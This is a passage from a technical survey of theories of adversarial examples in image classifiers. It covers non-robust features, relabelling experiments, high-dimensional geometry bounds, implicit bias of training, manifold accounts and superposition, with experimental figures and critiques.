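Networks trained on either set of altered images could classify ordinary photographs, but only the one trained on images from the robust network resisted attacks. Both were trained the same way, so the difference must come from the data. The new network was still much less robust than the network used to make its training images. At ε = 0.25, the robust accuracy of a similar network was 77.33% on its own altered training images, 62.49% on new images altered in the same way, and 48.27% on ordinary test images.

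Later tests with other attacks found less robustness. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reported about 19% accuracy under AutoAttack at an L2 budget of 0.5, and about 12% at an L∞ budget of 4/255. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the construction. The new network kept 42.2% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, while an adversarially trained network kept 83.2% and 61.6%.

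Crawford's group traced the loss to non-robust features that reappear in the new network. When they used that network to filter a second round of altered images, the results looked more like images from an ordinary network than from a robust one. A dataset does not fully determine which features a network learns, because a network can build a response to a visible shape out of many fragile patterns. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) raises the related objection that losing particular features would not explain why the whole set of inputs that a network assigns to a class has a much lower dimension in robust networks.

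### Training on labels that look wrong

The other construction changes only the faint patterns in each image. Ilyas's group took each training image x, chose a wrong class t, and ran 100 steps of projected gradient descent to make an ordinary network classify the image as t. They limited the L2 norm of the change to 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for a restricted version of ImageNet with nine groups of animals. They then labelled the altered image t and trained a new network on these pairs. To a person, every training image looks almost unchanged and has the wrong label.

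In one version they chose t at random, so the visible content did not predict the label. In the other they always chose the next class in the list, so all the CIFAR-10 images labelled "deer" showed cats, and a network that learned from the visible content would label new photographs of cats "deer". The table shows accuracy on unaltered test images with their correct labels.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
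|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Adversarial examples, random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Adversarial examples, next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give about 10% accuracy on either collection. The networks must have learned features in the perturbations that also occur in ordinary photographs of the target class.

This result is hard to explain by over-fitting or by a tilted boundary. In Tanay and Griffin's two-dimensional example, the attack mostly changes a coordinate that is unrelated to the class. A new classifier trained on such attacks would learn to predict the label from this useless coordinate and to associate the informative one with the opposite class, so it would do badly on ordinary inputs. Over-fitting to chance patterns in one training set would not help it classify new images either.

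In the version with random classes, the attack makes robust features slightly predictive of the new label, a flaw Goh (2019) measured in *Robust Feature Leakage*. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can move it by 0.1. Among images with the random label "cat", half the values rise from 1 to 1.1 and half from −1 to −0.9, so the average is 0.1 instead of 0. A network can learn from this slight correlation. Using only ten robust linear features, Goh reached 23.5% accuracy with random classes but 6.81% with the next-class version, where the robust features predict the wrong class.

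Ilyas's group also tested the new network from the next-class version against shifted labels. It gave the correct label for 43.7% of test images and the next class for 16.2%, so it relied more on the hidden patterns than on the visible content. When the group made the perturbations with a robust network instead, the new network gave the correct label for 5.8% and the next class for 65.5%.

Other researchers have reproduced the main result. On CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues obtained 62.0% accuracy with random classes and 33.4% with the next class. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) used random classes on five medical image collections with an L∞ budget of 4/255, and all five networks scored well above chance. The new network reached 59.24% on tissue images, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays for pneumonia,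 where guessing gives 50%.

### Why the same perturbation fools different networks

Two networks that learn from the same kind of data should pick up many of the same faint patterns. A perturbation that flips those patterns for one network should then fool the other and push it towards the same wrong label. This would explain why Szegedy's group found that adversarial examples transfer between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST, and why Goodfellow's group saw matching mistakes.

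Ilyas and colleagues used five network designs to test whether shared features explain why attacks transfer. They trained each design on the next-class images made by attacking a ResNet-50, and measured its accuracy on ordinary test images. They also trained each design on the original data and attacked it with adversarial examples from the ResNet-50. The designs that reached higher accuracy after training on the next-class images were also fooled more often by the transferred attacks. The pattern held when the group counted only attacks that produced the intended wrong label. Five designs are a small sample, but the result is what we would expect if the networks learn shared features.

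### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that attacks can also exploit quirks of a single network. He trained ten extra networks, f₁ to f₁₀, on the same data as the target network f. For an image with the correct label y and a chosen wrong class t, he looked for a change that minimised

L(f, x′, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x′, y).

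The first term makes the target network give the wrong answer, and the second keeps the other ten right. Any pattern that most networks use to recognise t would mislead the other ten too, so the search avoids it. Nakkiran attacked ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, then repeated the next-class experiment with the altered images. The last two columns show how often a network trained on those images gave ordinary test images their correct label and how often it gave them the next class.

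| Attack | Success on target | Transfer to a new network | Correct label | Next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent, L∞ 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L∞ 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, L2 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L2 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His adversarial examples fooled the target almost every time, yet they did not transfer, and networks trained on them learned only the visible content.

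In a second demonstration, Nakkiran used data with no fragile pattern. The images were entirely black or entirely white, with a little pixel noise, and he mislabeled 10% of them. A linear classifier could separate the two classes under L∞ changes of up to 0.9. A ResNet-18 that fitted 99.9% of the 10,000 training labels misclassified almost every test image after a change of 0.01. The same network was robust after one pass through the data, before it had fitted the wrong labels, which agrees with what Sanyal's group found about label noise.

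Nakkiran also considered the definition of a non-robust feature to be empty. For any robust feature, one can construct another function that has the same value on every natural image but the opposite value at points very close to each image. This function is just as useful, and a tiny perturbation can flip it, so every dataset has non-robust features. The definition helps explain vulnerability only when combined with facts about which functions networks learn.

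In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so removing the quirks of individual networks would not eliminate them all. They added that Nakkiran's examples did not transfer between networks, and that training on them did not help a network classify ordinary images, as expected if shared, useful features cause transfer. They agreed that the definition is too loose, since it also covers a mixture of a useful robust feature and a useless fragile one. The next-class experiment rules out that case, because an attack on such a mixture would flip only the useless part.

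Crawford and colleagues estimated how common the two kinds are. For each successful attack on a network, they measured how much the perturbation changed the average output of four other networks that differed only in their random starting weights. They divided that change by the typical difference between unaltered images of the two classes. A ratio close to zero means the attack exploited a quirk of one network. The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 with a ratio below 0.1. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that keeps the loss low when the weights change slightly.

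| L∞ budget | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware minimisation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

At the smallest perturbation budget, most attacks exploit quirks of the individual network, but at 8/255 almost every attack on the ordinary network uses patterns that the other networks share. Sharpness-aware minimisation removed many of the quirks but did not make the shared features harder to flip. Flipping them took an average L2 perturbation of 0.38 with or without it, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training. The measure counts any pattern that fools similar networks as a feature of the data, so some of these features may instead be flaws shared by networks of the same design.

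*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) explains the relabelling result without useful features. In this model, natural images lie on a thin sheet, and a network's boundary runs just below the images of cats and just above those of guacamole. An attack pushes each cat image down through the boundary and each guacamole image up through it. A second network, trained on the moved images with their new labels, has to put its boundary just above the moved cats and just below the moved guacamole, which is roughly where the first boundary was. The original cats are then on the correct side again, although the up-down direction has no connection with the class of a natural image. Crossing the boundary cannot be the whole explanation, because Nakkiran's images also cross the first network's boundary, and networks trained on them do not recover it.

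### Are these features useful to anything else?

Li, Wang and their co-authors argued that a truly useful feature should also help networks that learn in other ways. They used the filtering method to make robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10, then trained networks on each version with ordinary labeled training and with three methods that use no labels: matching altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. To measure how much each network had learned about the classes, they trained a linear classifier on its output. With the worst training method for each version, accuracy relative to the original images was 79% for the robust images and 31% for the non-robust ones. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between training methods, even when the networks had the same design.

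Li and colleagues described non-robust features as shortcuts that work for one kind of training. Their result limits the Ilyas group's claim but does not refute it, because that claim is about correlation with labels. Training without labels does not reward a network for learning a faint pattern that is useful only for telling the classes apart.

The patterns also stop helping when images change in ordinary ways. Mouton and colleagues tested their medical networks on images with blur, noise and altered contrast. On tissue images, the normally trained network's accuracy fell from 88.55% to 24.89%, while the adversarially trained network's fell from 76.08% to 45.78%. The adversarially trained network did better on the altered images in four of the five collections.

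Non-robust features might even cause mistakes on unaltered images. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that, of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified 2,140 (4.3%) that a robust version got right. The robust version misclassified 5,002 that the ordinary one got right. When the researchers removed fine detail from the 2,140 images, the ordinary network classified 31.8% of them correctly. This figure overstates the harm the detail does, because the network had misclassified every image in the set, so any alteration could only raise its accuracy. When the researchers transplanted the fine detail into other images, the wrong label carried over in only 0.17% of cases. The detail evidently causes mistakes only in combination with the image around it, so an attacker could not use it as a fixed texture to paste into any image.

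### What a student would learn from its teacher

If adversarial examples arise from non-robust features, distillation can pass on the teacher's vulnerability along with its accuracy. A photograph of a cat may by chance contain a faint pattern typical of dogs. A teacher that relies on this pattern gives "dog" a slightly higher probability, and a student that learns the same pattern can match the soft label more closely. Nothing in distillation trains the student to ignore the pattern. Defensive distillation uses an ordinary teacher, so under this explanation the student should keep the teacher's non-robust features.

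Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that the relabelling experiment is an indirect form of distillation, since a trained network chose the labels. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for two epochs, to a test accuracy of 63.1%, and used it to label the training images. He kept only the 18,768 images it mislabelled and did not alter them. A new network trained on these images with their incorrect labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. He also used a digit classifier to label pictures of clothing, and a new network trained only on those labelled pictures recognised 91.04% of MNIST digits.

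Engstrom and colleagues accepted the comparison with distillation but said that the new network learns the first one's features. It cannot be copying the first network's weights, because the experiment also works between different architectures. Labels from a trained network are not enough to make the experiment work, since Nakkiran's images had them too.

The filtering experiment gives the clearest sign that the choice of teacher matters. A new network trained on images made from a robust network gained some robustness, while one trained on images made the same way from an ordinary network gained almost none. But the features reached the new network through altered images, each with a single label. Neither this experiment nor Wallace's measured what soft labels pass on. Measuring that requires comparing students of ordinary and robust teachers, as later work on distillation has done.

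## High-dimensional geometry and the bias of training

An image with thousands of pixel values is a point in a space of thousands of dimensions, where volume and distance behave differently than in two or three. Several researchers have argued that, because of this geometry, almost every input is close to one the classifier gets wrong, whatever features it uses. Others have looked for the cause of adversarial examples in how networks are built and in which solution training selects.

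### Concentration of measure

A random point on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions has coordinates whose squares add up to 1, so each coordinate is typically about 1/√n in size. When n is large, a single coordinate is close to Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n.

In 500 dimensions this standard deviation is 0.045, so about 95% of the surface lies within 0.09 of the equator, the set of points whose first coordinate is zero. On a sphere in three dimensions, the same band covers only 9% of the surface. The choice of coordinate makes no difference, so most of the high-dimensional surface lies near any given equator. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure.

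### Errors close to every point on a sphere

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, applied this fact to an artificial task. The two classes are the points on two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3.

If a classifier gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong in 500 dimensions, the errors are furthest from the other points, on average, when they form a single round cap. A random point's first coordinate is approximately Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√500, and it exceeds 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time. A cap centered on the first axis therefore begins at 2.33/√500 = 0.104. A typical point has a first coordinate near zero, so it is only about 0.10 from an error, while two random points are about 1.41 apart and the other class is 0.3 away. In three dimensions, a cap with 1% of the surface begins at 0.98,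 and a point on the equator is 1.27 from it.

In general, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where μ is the error rate and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Greater accuracy increases this limit very slowly. With one error in 10 million points, the limit in 500 dimensions is 0.23, so making errors 100,000 times rarer little more than doubles the distance.

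Gilmer's group trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points and found no errors in 20 million new ones. They then found errors by using an attack that could move a point only along its own sphere. The average distance to these errors from points on the inner sphere was 0.18. In another 60 networks of three designs, the distances were close to the theoretical maximum for their error rates whenever those rates were high enough to measure. Any classifier with the same error rate would therefore have had errors about as close.

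The argument does not apply to a classifier with no errors. One of the three designs used units that square their inputs, which suits this task, and it learned a perfect boundary from 50 million training points. When trained on 1 million, it learned a boundary that was wrong along most of the 500 axes, but it made no mistakes on 20 million random points because the deviations along different axes cancel out on a typical point.

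### Errors in random noise

Noisy copies of one image cover a sphere around it nearly evenly, though real images do not cover a sphere evenly. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each of n pixel values almost always moves an image by about σ√n. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) used this geometry to link attacks to ordinary mistakes on noisy images.

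For a linear classifier that misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies, the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is exactly

σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − μ).

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, this distance is 0.23. A noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, is about 5.54 from the original. Random noise must therefore be more than 20 times larger than an attack to cause an error 1% of the time. A single flat boundary produces the same gap between noise and attack that led Szegedy's group to propose rare blind spots.

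Ford and colleagues compared the formula with networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. Most distances were close to the linear prediction. The adversarially trained network differed most from the prediction, and its errors were further away than predicted.

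A theorem about Gaussian noise gives a related limit for every classifier, linear or not. Suppose noise with standard deviation σ is added to copies of an image, and the classifier gets a share μ of them wrong. If μ is below one half, at least half of all the noisy copies are within σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) of an error. The limit applies only to the noisy copies, so the clean image could be further from an error. This was the case for one MNIST network from Mądry's group, which adversarial training made resistant to small attacks but no more accurate in noise.

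If errors on noisy images and adversarial examples are related, reducing one should reduce the other. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training made networks more accurate on noisy images, and training on Gaussian noise moderately improved resistance to attack. Errors on noisy images are also difficult to eliminate, however. After training with noise of σ = 0.15, a network classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images. Adversarial training leaves the same kind of gap between training and test accuracy.

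### Separated classes

The sphere argument requires data that spread out equally in all directions. MNIST digits vary much more in some directions than in others, and Gilmer's group used this to construct a hypothetical set of errors that contained 1% of the digits but was 6.59 away from the average digit in the L2 norm. A real convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3, so its accuracy alone did not force its errors to be that close. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats the sphere bound as a warning about geometry, not as proof that robustness on real images is impossible.

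People still label the altered images correctly, which is also evidence that a robust classifier exists. A theory that assumes no classifier could solve the task robustly would therefore not explain adversarial examples.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* tested whether images from different classes are far enough apart for a classifier to be robust. The table gives the smallest L∞ distance between any two images with different labels.

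| Data | A test and a training image | Two training images | Typical attack budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few duplicates with conflicting labels and a few very noisy images. In every row, the distance is more than twice the budget.

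If whole classes are at least 2r apart, assigning each input to the nearest class is both accurate and robust to changes smaller than r. An image of a cat is at distance 0 from the cat class and at least 2r from every other class. After a change smaller than r, it is less than r from the cat class and more than r from every other class, so it is still classified as a cat.

The proof depends on the distance between entire classes, including images nobody has photographed, but the table only gives distances between finite samples. In high dimensions, samples are far apart almost regardless of their labels. Among 10,000 random points on the inner sphere used by Gilmer's group, the closest two were 1.25 apart. If the two halves of that sphere were different classes, the samples would look well separated even though the halves touch. The measurements show that a robust classifier could exist for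 current test images, but they are weak evidence that the underlying classes are separate.

The rule also requires knowing every possible member of each class, and no training set contains them all. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) similarly says the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the importance of training set size.

### Networks with random weights

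The sphere argument applies to every classifier but depends on the data. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved a result that holds for any data, using ReLU networks with random weights in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. For most such networks and most inputs x of dimension d, following the gradient finds a change that flips the sign of the output and has an L2 norm of about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors.

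Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, showed that one step is enough when the hidden layer is wider than the input. Their argument combines three facts about a random network f and an input of length √d:

- The output f(x) is around 1 in size, because it is a sum of many random terms that largely cancel.
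- The gradient has a length of around 1.
- The gradient hardly changes within any distance much smaller than √d.

The function is therefore almost linear around x, and a step of constant length in the direction that moves the output toward zero is enough to change its sign. For a CIFAR-10 image scaled to length √3,072 ≈ 55, such a step might be a few units long. This is a proved case of the near-linearity that Goodfellow's group proposed.

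Later proofs removed most restrictions on the network's shape. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) covered deep networks with a fixed number of layers, and *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) covered other activation functions. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) covered convolutional networks, which are commonly used to process images. It proved that, with a probability of at least 95%, a single gradient step of constant length flips the answer of a random convolutional network. The proof requires a fixed number of layers, limits on their widths and a smooth activation function, so it does not cover ReLU.

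These theorems describe networks before training. Training could in principle remove the weakness, but on MNIST it evidently did not. Daniely and Schacham trained networks of two to eight layers to tell odd digits from even ones, with every image scaled to length 28. For most of the 1,000 digits they attacked, a change of length a few units was enough to flip the network's answer.

### When training misses a robust solution

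*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) compares the network that training finds with a robust one that fits the same data. The simplest example has d training inputs in d dimensions. Input i has √d in its i-th coordinate and zeros elsewhere. Half of the inputs are labeled +1 and half −1. With d = 10,000, each input has length 100.

Consider two networks with one hidden unit per training input. Unit j adds its activation to the output if input j has the label +1 and subtracts it otherwise. When the network receives an input x, unit j computes one of these:

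- robust network: ReLU(2xⱼ·x/d − 1)
- fragile network: ReLU(xⱼ·x/d)

Both networks give the correct output, exactly +1 or −1, on every training input. In the robust network, each input activates only its own unit, and the ReLU sets every other unit from −1 to zero. Any change to the input that activates another unit or switches off its own must have length at least √d/2 = 50, so a shorter change cannot alter the sign of the output.

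In the fragile network, the other 9,999 units are exactly at zero, so any increase in their input activates them. If we start with an input labeled +1 and add 0.04 to each of the 5,000 coordinates that belong to inputs labeled −1, each of the 5,000 matching units rises by only 0.0004. Together, they subtract 2 from the output and turn +1 into −1. The change to the input has length 0.04 × √5,000 ≈ 2.8.

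Training favours small weights, which here means the fragile network. Earlier theorems had established that when gradient training with the logistic loss fits all the labels of a two-layer ReLU network, the proportions of its weights approach a stationary point of the problem

minimise the sum of squared weights, subject to an output of at least 1 on the correct side for every training input.

At a stationary point, no small permitted change to the weights improves the objective to first order. If we count the constant −1 as a weight, the robust network has a sum of squares of 20,004, and the fragile one has 10,001. The robust network's sum is larger because of the constants that keep the other units safely switched off. For a linear classifier, small weights in this problem mean a wide gap between the classes, but with hidden units, keeping the weights small can conflict with keeping the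 gap wide.

The example shows which way the preference runs, but not where training ends. For that, Vardi and colleagues proved that every stationary point is fragile when the training inputs are nearly perpendicular and not too numerous. The argument has four steps:

1. At a stationary point, each unit's weights are a sum of training inputs with non-negative multipliers. An input has a plus sign if its label matches the direction in which the unit moves the output, and a minus sign otherwise.
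2. Add up all the training inputs labelled +1, subtract all those labelled −1, and call a small multiple of the result z. Because the inputs are nearly perpendicular, subtracting z from an input labelled +1 cannot strengthen any unit that raises the output, and it pushes up the units that lower the output.
3. Some of the latter units may start below zero, where a push has no effect. Their starting values have a limit, so a first part of z brings them all to zero and the rest takes full effect.
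4. The output on every training input is exactly 1 in size, so a fall of 2 reverses the label. The length of z needed for this is at most a constant times √(d/m), where m is the number of training inputs and both classes are reasonably common.

When there are about d nearly perpendicular training inputs, each of length √d, the length of the perturbation z stays constant as d grows. Adding z to the inputs of one class and subtracting it from those of the other makes the network misclassify every training input. Because z depends only on the data, it works against every two-layer network that training might reach, which may be another reason adversarial examples transfer between networks.

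The theorem applies only when there are fewer training examples than input dimensions, and it does not cover test data. In experiments with random inputs in up to 1,000 dimensions, Vardi and colleagues used as many as d^1.5 training examples, where d is the number of dimensions. A single small change still reversed the network's predicted labels for at least 92% of them. Widening the hidden layer from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference.

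*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removed both limits for data in clusters whose centres are nearly perpendicular. With slightly more training examples than clusters, the trained network is accurate on new data, however many parameters it has. There is a network that only a change of order √d can fool, but training leads to one that a much smaller change can fool on test inputs. A network can therefore have as many parameters as the law of robustness requires, avoid harmful over-fitting and still be easy to fool.

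Gilmer's group saw a similar effect on the two spheres. They initialized their network of squaring units with weights that classified every point correctly, then trained it further. After 1,000 steps the average loss had fallen, but an attack could again find errors.

The proofs apply to networks with one hidden layer and to training with infinitely small steps. They also assume that the data form nearly perpendicular clusters, which is a strong assumption for photographs, since different classes share backgrounds, colours and textures. Even so, the results provide a counterexample to the sphere argument, because they describe tasks where the geometry permits a robust network but ordinary training fails to find one.

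### On and off the data manifold

Natural images probably lie near a data manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible images. According to one account, adversarial examples are off the manifold, where training hardly constrains the network's outputs. Boundary tilting is a linear version of this account.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because in the two-sphere task, where the manifold is known exactly, the attack found errors without leaving it. Stutz, Hein and Schiele used generative models of images to search along an approximate manifold. They found that ordinary attacks tend to leave the manifold, but that adversarial examples also exist on it. They regarded the on-manifold examples as ordinary generalisation errors, which a more accurate network would make less often. Greater accuracy need not reduce errors off the manifold, because ordinary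 test images do not come from that region.

The dimpled manifold model describes how off-manifold adversarial examples could arise during training. In this model, the decision boundary first moves close to the manifold of natural images, then develops shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. The dimples form easily because the boundary only has to bend slightly. This explanation fits the small size and noise-like look of many perturbations, but it does not explain the errors that Gilmer's group found by moving along the manifold.

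These accounts need a measure of where the manifold is, and nobody has an exact one for photographs. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) proposes a formal framework that separates how much of the data lies close to a boundary from whether a particular attack can reach that boundary.

### Too many dimensions for each class

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* examines the dimension of the network's own classes rather than that of the data. It defines a class's perceptual manifold as the set of all inputs that a network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. Photographs that people would call cats vary in relatively few ways. If the network's perceptual manifold for cats extends in nearly every direction, it contains vastly more images than people would call cats and passes close to almost any other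 image.

To sample a region, the researchers started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network was confident enough. They then estimated the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ of the samples along perpendicular directions:

(Σλ)² / Σλ².

If 100 directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 100. If one direction has a variance of 9 and nine others have a variance of 1 each, the ratio is only 3.6, because the first direction accounts for half the total variance.

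The other estimate compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the chance that the second distance is more than μ times the first is μ^(−d). For μ = 1.1, this is 83% in two dimensions and 15% in 20, so nearly equal distances indicate a high dimension. This method underestimates high dimensions unless the number of samples is very large, and the researchers treated its results for networks as lower bounds.

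| Images or network | Total dimensions | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | 3,072 | about 10 |
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 |
| ImageNet photographs of one class | 150,528 | about 20 |
| Ordinary ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 |

CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, had similarly large regions, even for a meaningless string of letters. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have regions of lower dimension, and the same trend appeared on ImageNet. Most samples looked like noise to people. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, however, three classes with participation ratios of 80 to 140 produced recognisable deer, dogs and horses.

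The paper also gives a geometric reason for the link. If a region is a wide d-dimensional ellipsoid in D dimensions, its expected squared distance from a random point is roughly (D − d)/6. For CIFAR-10, this is 509 at d = 20, 470 at d = 250 and 2 at d = 3,060. Measured distances from noise to the real regions also fell as d increased, and distances from photographs were only slightly smaller.

This formula explains ordinary networks better than robust ones. An L∞ budget of 8/255 allows a squared L2 change of at most about 3, so a region of 250 dimensions should be much too far away to reach. Yet the network with 71% robust accuracy still fails on more than a quarter of test images within that budget. The formula does not account for the fact that an attack needs only a wrong answer, not a confident one. The shape and position of a region must also matter, as well as its dimension.

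Part of the correlation may come from the method of measurement. Random noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions. If a fragile network becomes confident after a tiny change to the noise, the samples are still almost pure noise, so their participation ratio is bound to be high. The estimate then partly measures how easily an attack succeeds from noise, which is close to what robust accuracy measures. The 90% confidence threshold also selects more extreme inputs for robust networks, which are usually only 60% to 70% confident in test images they classify correctly, while ordinary networks often exceed 95%.

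The correlation also doesn't establish the direction of causation. Adversarial training might make a network robust by shrinking the regions, or it might produce the two effects separately. None of the 18 networks had been trained specifically to have a lower dimension. A direct test would add that goal to ordinary training, without adversarial examples, and then attack the resulting network.

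## More features than dimensions inside the network

Another possible cause of adversarial examples is superposition, in which a hidden layer stores more features than it has dimensions. A layer has one dimension for each of its units, but an image can have far more features worth detecting, such as a curve, a patch of red or a dog's snout. Each feature has its own direction in the layer's space, and when features outnumber dimensions, the directions cannot all be perpendicular. Reading one feature then also picks up part of every feature whose direction overlaps with it, which is called interference. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks learn to store features this way and found signs that it makes them easier to attack.

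### The toy model

The input to the toy model is a list x of n feature values. Each value is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise lies anywhere between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction of feature i. Before the bias b and the ReLU take effect, the network's reading of feature i is

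wᵢ·h = ‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ,

where the sum runs over all the other features. The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference.

Without the ReLU, the network does best by keeping the m most important features and ignoring the rest. With the ReLU, a negative bias can push small interference below zero, and the ReLU then removes it. This works well if features rarely occur together, because the interference then usually comes from one feature at a time. Elhage and colleagues trained such a network to store five features in two dimensions. When every feature was always present, it kept two. At 80% sparsity it kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

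### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose the directions are w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0.5, 0.87) and w₃ = (0.5, −0.87). Each has length 1, and w₁ overlaps with w₂ and w₃ by 0.5 each. The reading of feature 1 is x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5x₃. A bias of −0.5 removes the interference from either of the other features alone, however strong it is. In the table, feature 1 is always absent, so its output should be zero.

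| Input | x₂ | x₃ | Reading | Output for feature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 2 present | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| The same, with x₂ raised by 0.2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The same, with x₃ raised by 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The same, with both raised by 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Either push alone has no effect, but together they make the network detect a feature that is not there. If each feature is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, features 2 and 3 occur together in only one input in 10,000. Training therefore puts little pressure on the network to avoid this mistake, but an attacker can produce the combination at will.

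With more features, each push can be smaller. If a feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 others, adding 0.1 to each of those others raises the first feature's reading by 1, as much as if that feature were present at full strength. This is the same dot-product argument that Goodfellow's group made, but here the many small weights come from interference.

The gain is smaller when the L2 norm limits the attack. The most damaging change of length η then moves the reading by η times the length of the feature's row of overlaps. In the example, this row is (1, 0.5, 0.5), which has length 1.22. When n directions of length 1 are spread evenly over m dimensions, the row has length √(n/m). For 100 features in 20 dimensions, the attack moves the reading about 2.2 times as far as it would without overlap.

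Training gives toy models better directions than these where possible. The ReLU makes negative interference harmless when only one feature is present, so training tends to produce opposite directions. But some directions in the pentagon already overlap positively.

### Changing superposition and changing robustness

Elhage's group measured superposition as the number of features per dimension, estimated by dividing the sum of the squared weights by the number of dimensions, m. As they made the features sparser, superposition appeared, and the network became more than three times as vulnerable to input changes with an L2 length of 10% of the average input's. Vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. The group also noted that unlimited training data might not help, because superposition is still the best solution when features are sparse. In the account of Schmidt's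 group, by contrast, more data closes the gap.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) extended these experiments and argued that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They trained 30 toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions, varying the share of features present in each input from 100% to 10%. Under the attack Elhage's group used, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99. Under a gradient attack, vulnerability also rose with superposition, except for a dip where the features formed opposite pairs.

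In this experiment, Gorton and Lewis varied superposition only by changing how sparse the data was, and sparser data could affect robustness in other ways. They argued that any such effect should work against their result, because sparse inputs leave more ReLU units at zero, which gives a gradient attack less gradient information to use.

Gorton and Lewis held sparsity fixed and trained models adversarially, giving equal weight to ordinary and attacked inputs. The resulting models had fewer features per dimension and were harder to fool. In the pair of models they examined most closely, the average overlap between different features was about twice as large in the ordinary model as in the robust one. Robust models were also harder to fool than their number of features per dimension would predict, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number. In a similar earlier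 experiment by Elhage's group, superposition disappeared completely only when the training attacks were 80% as long as the input.

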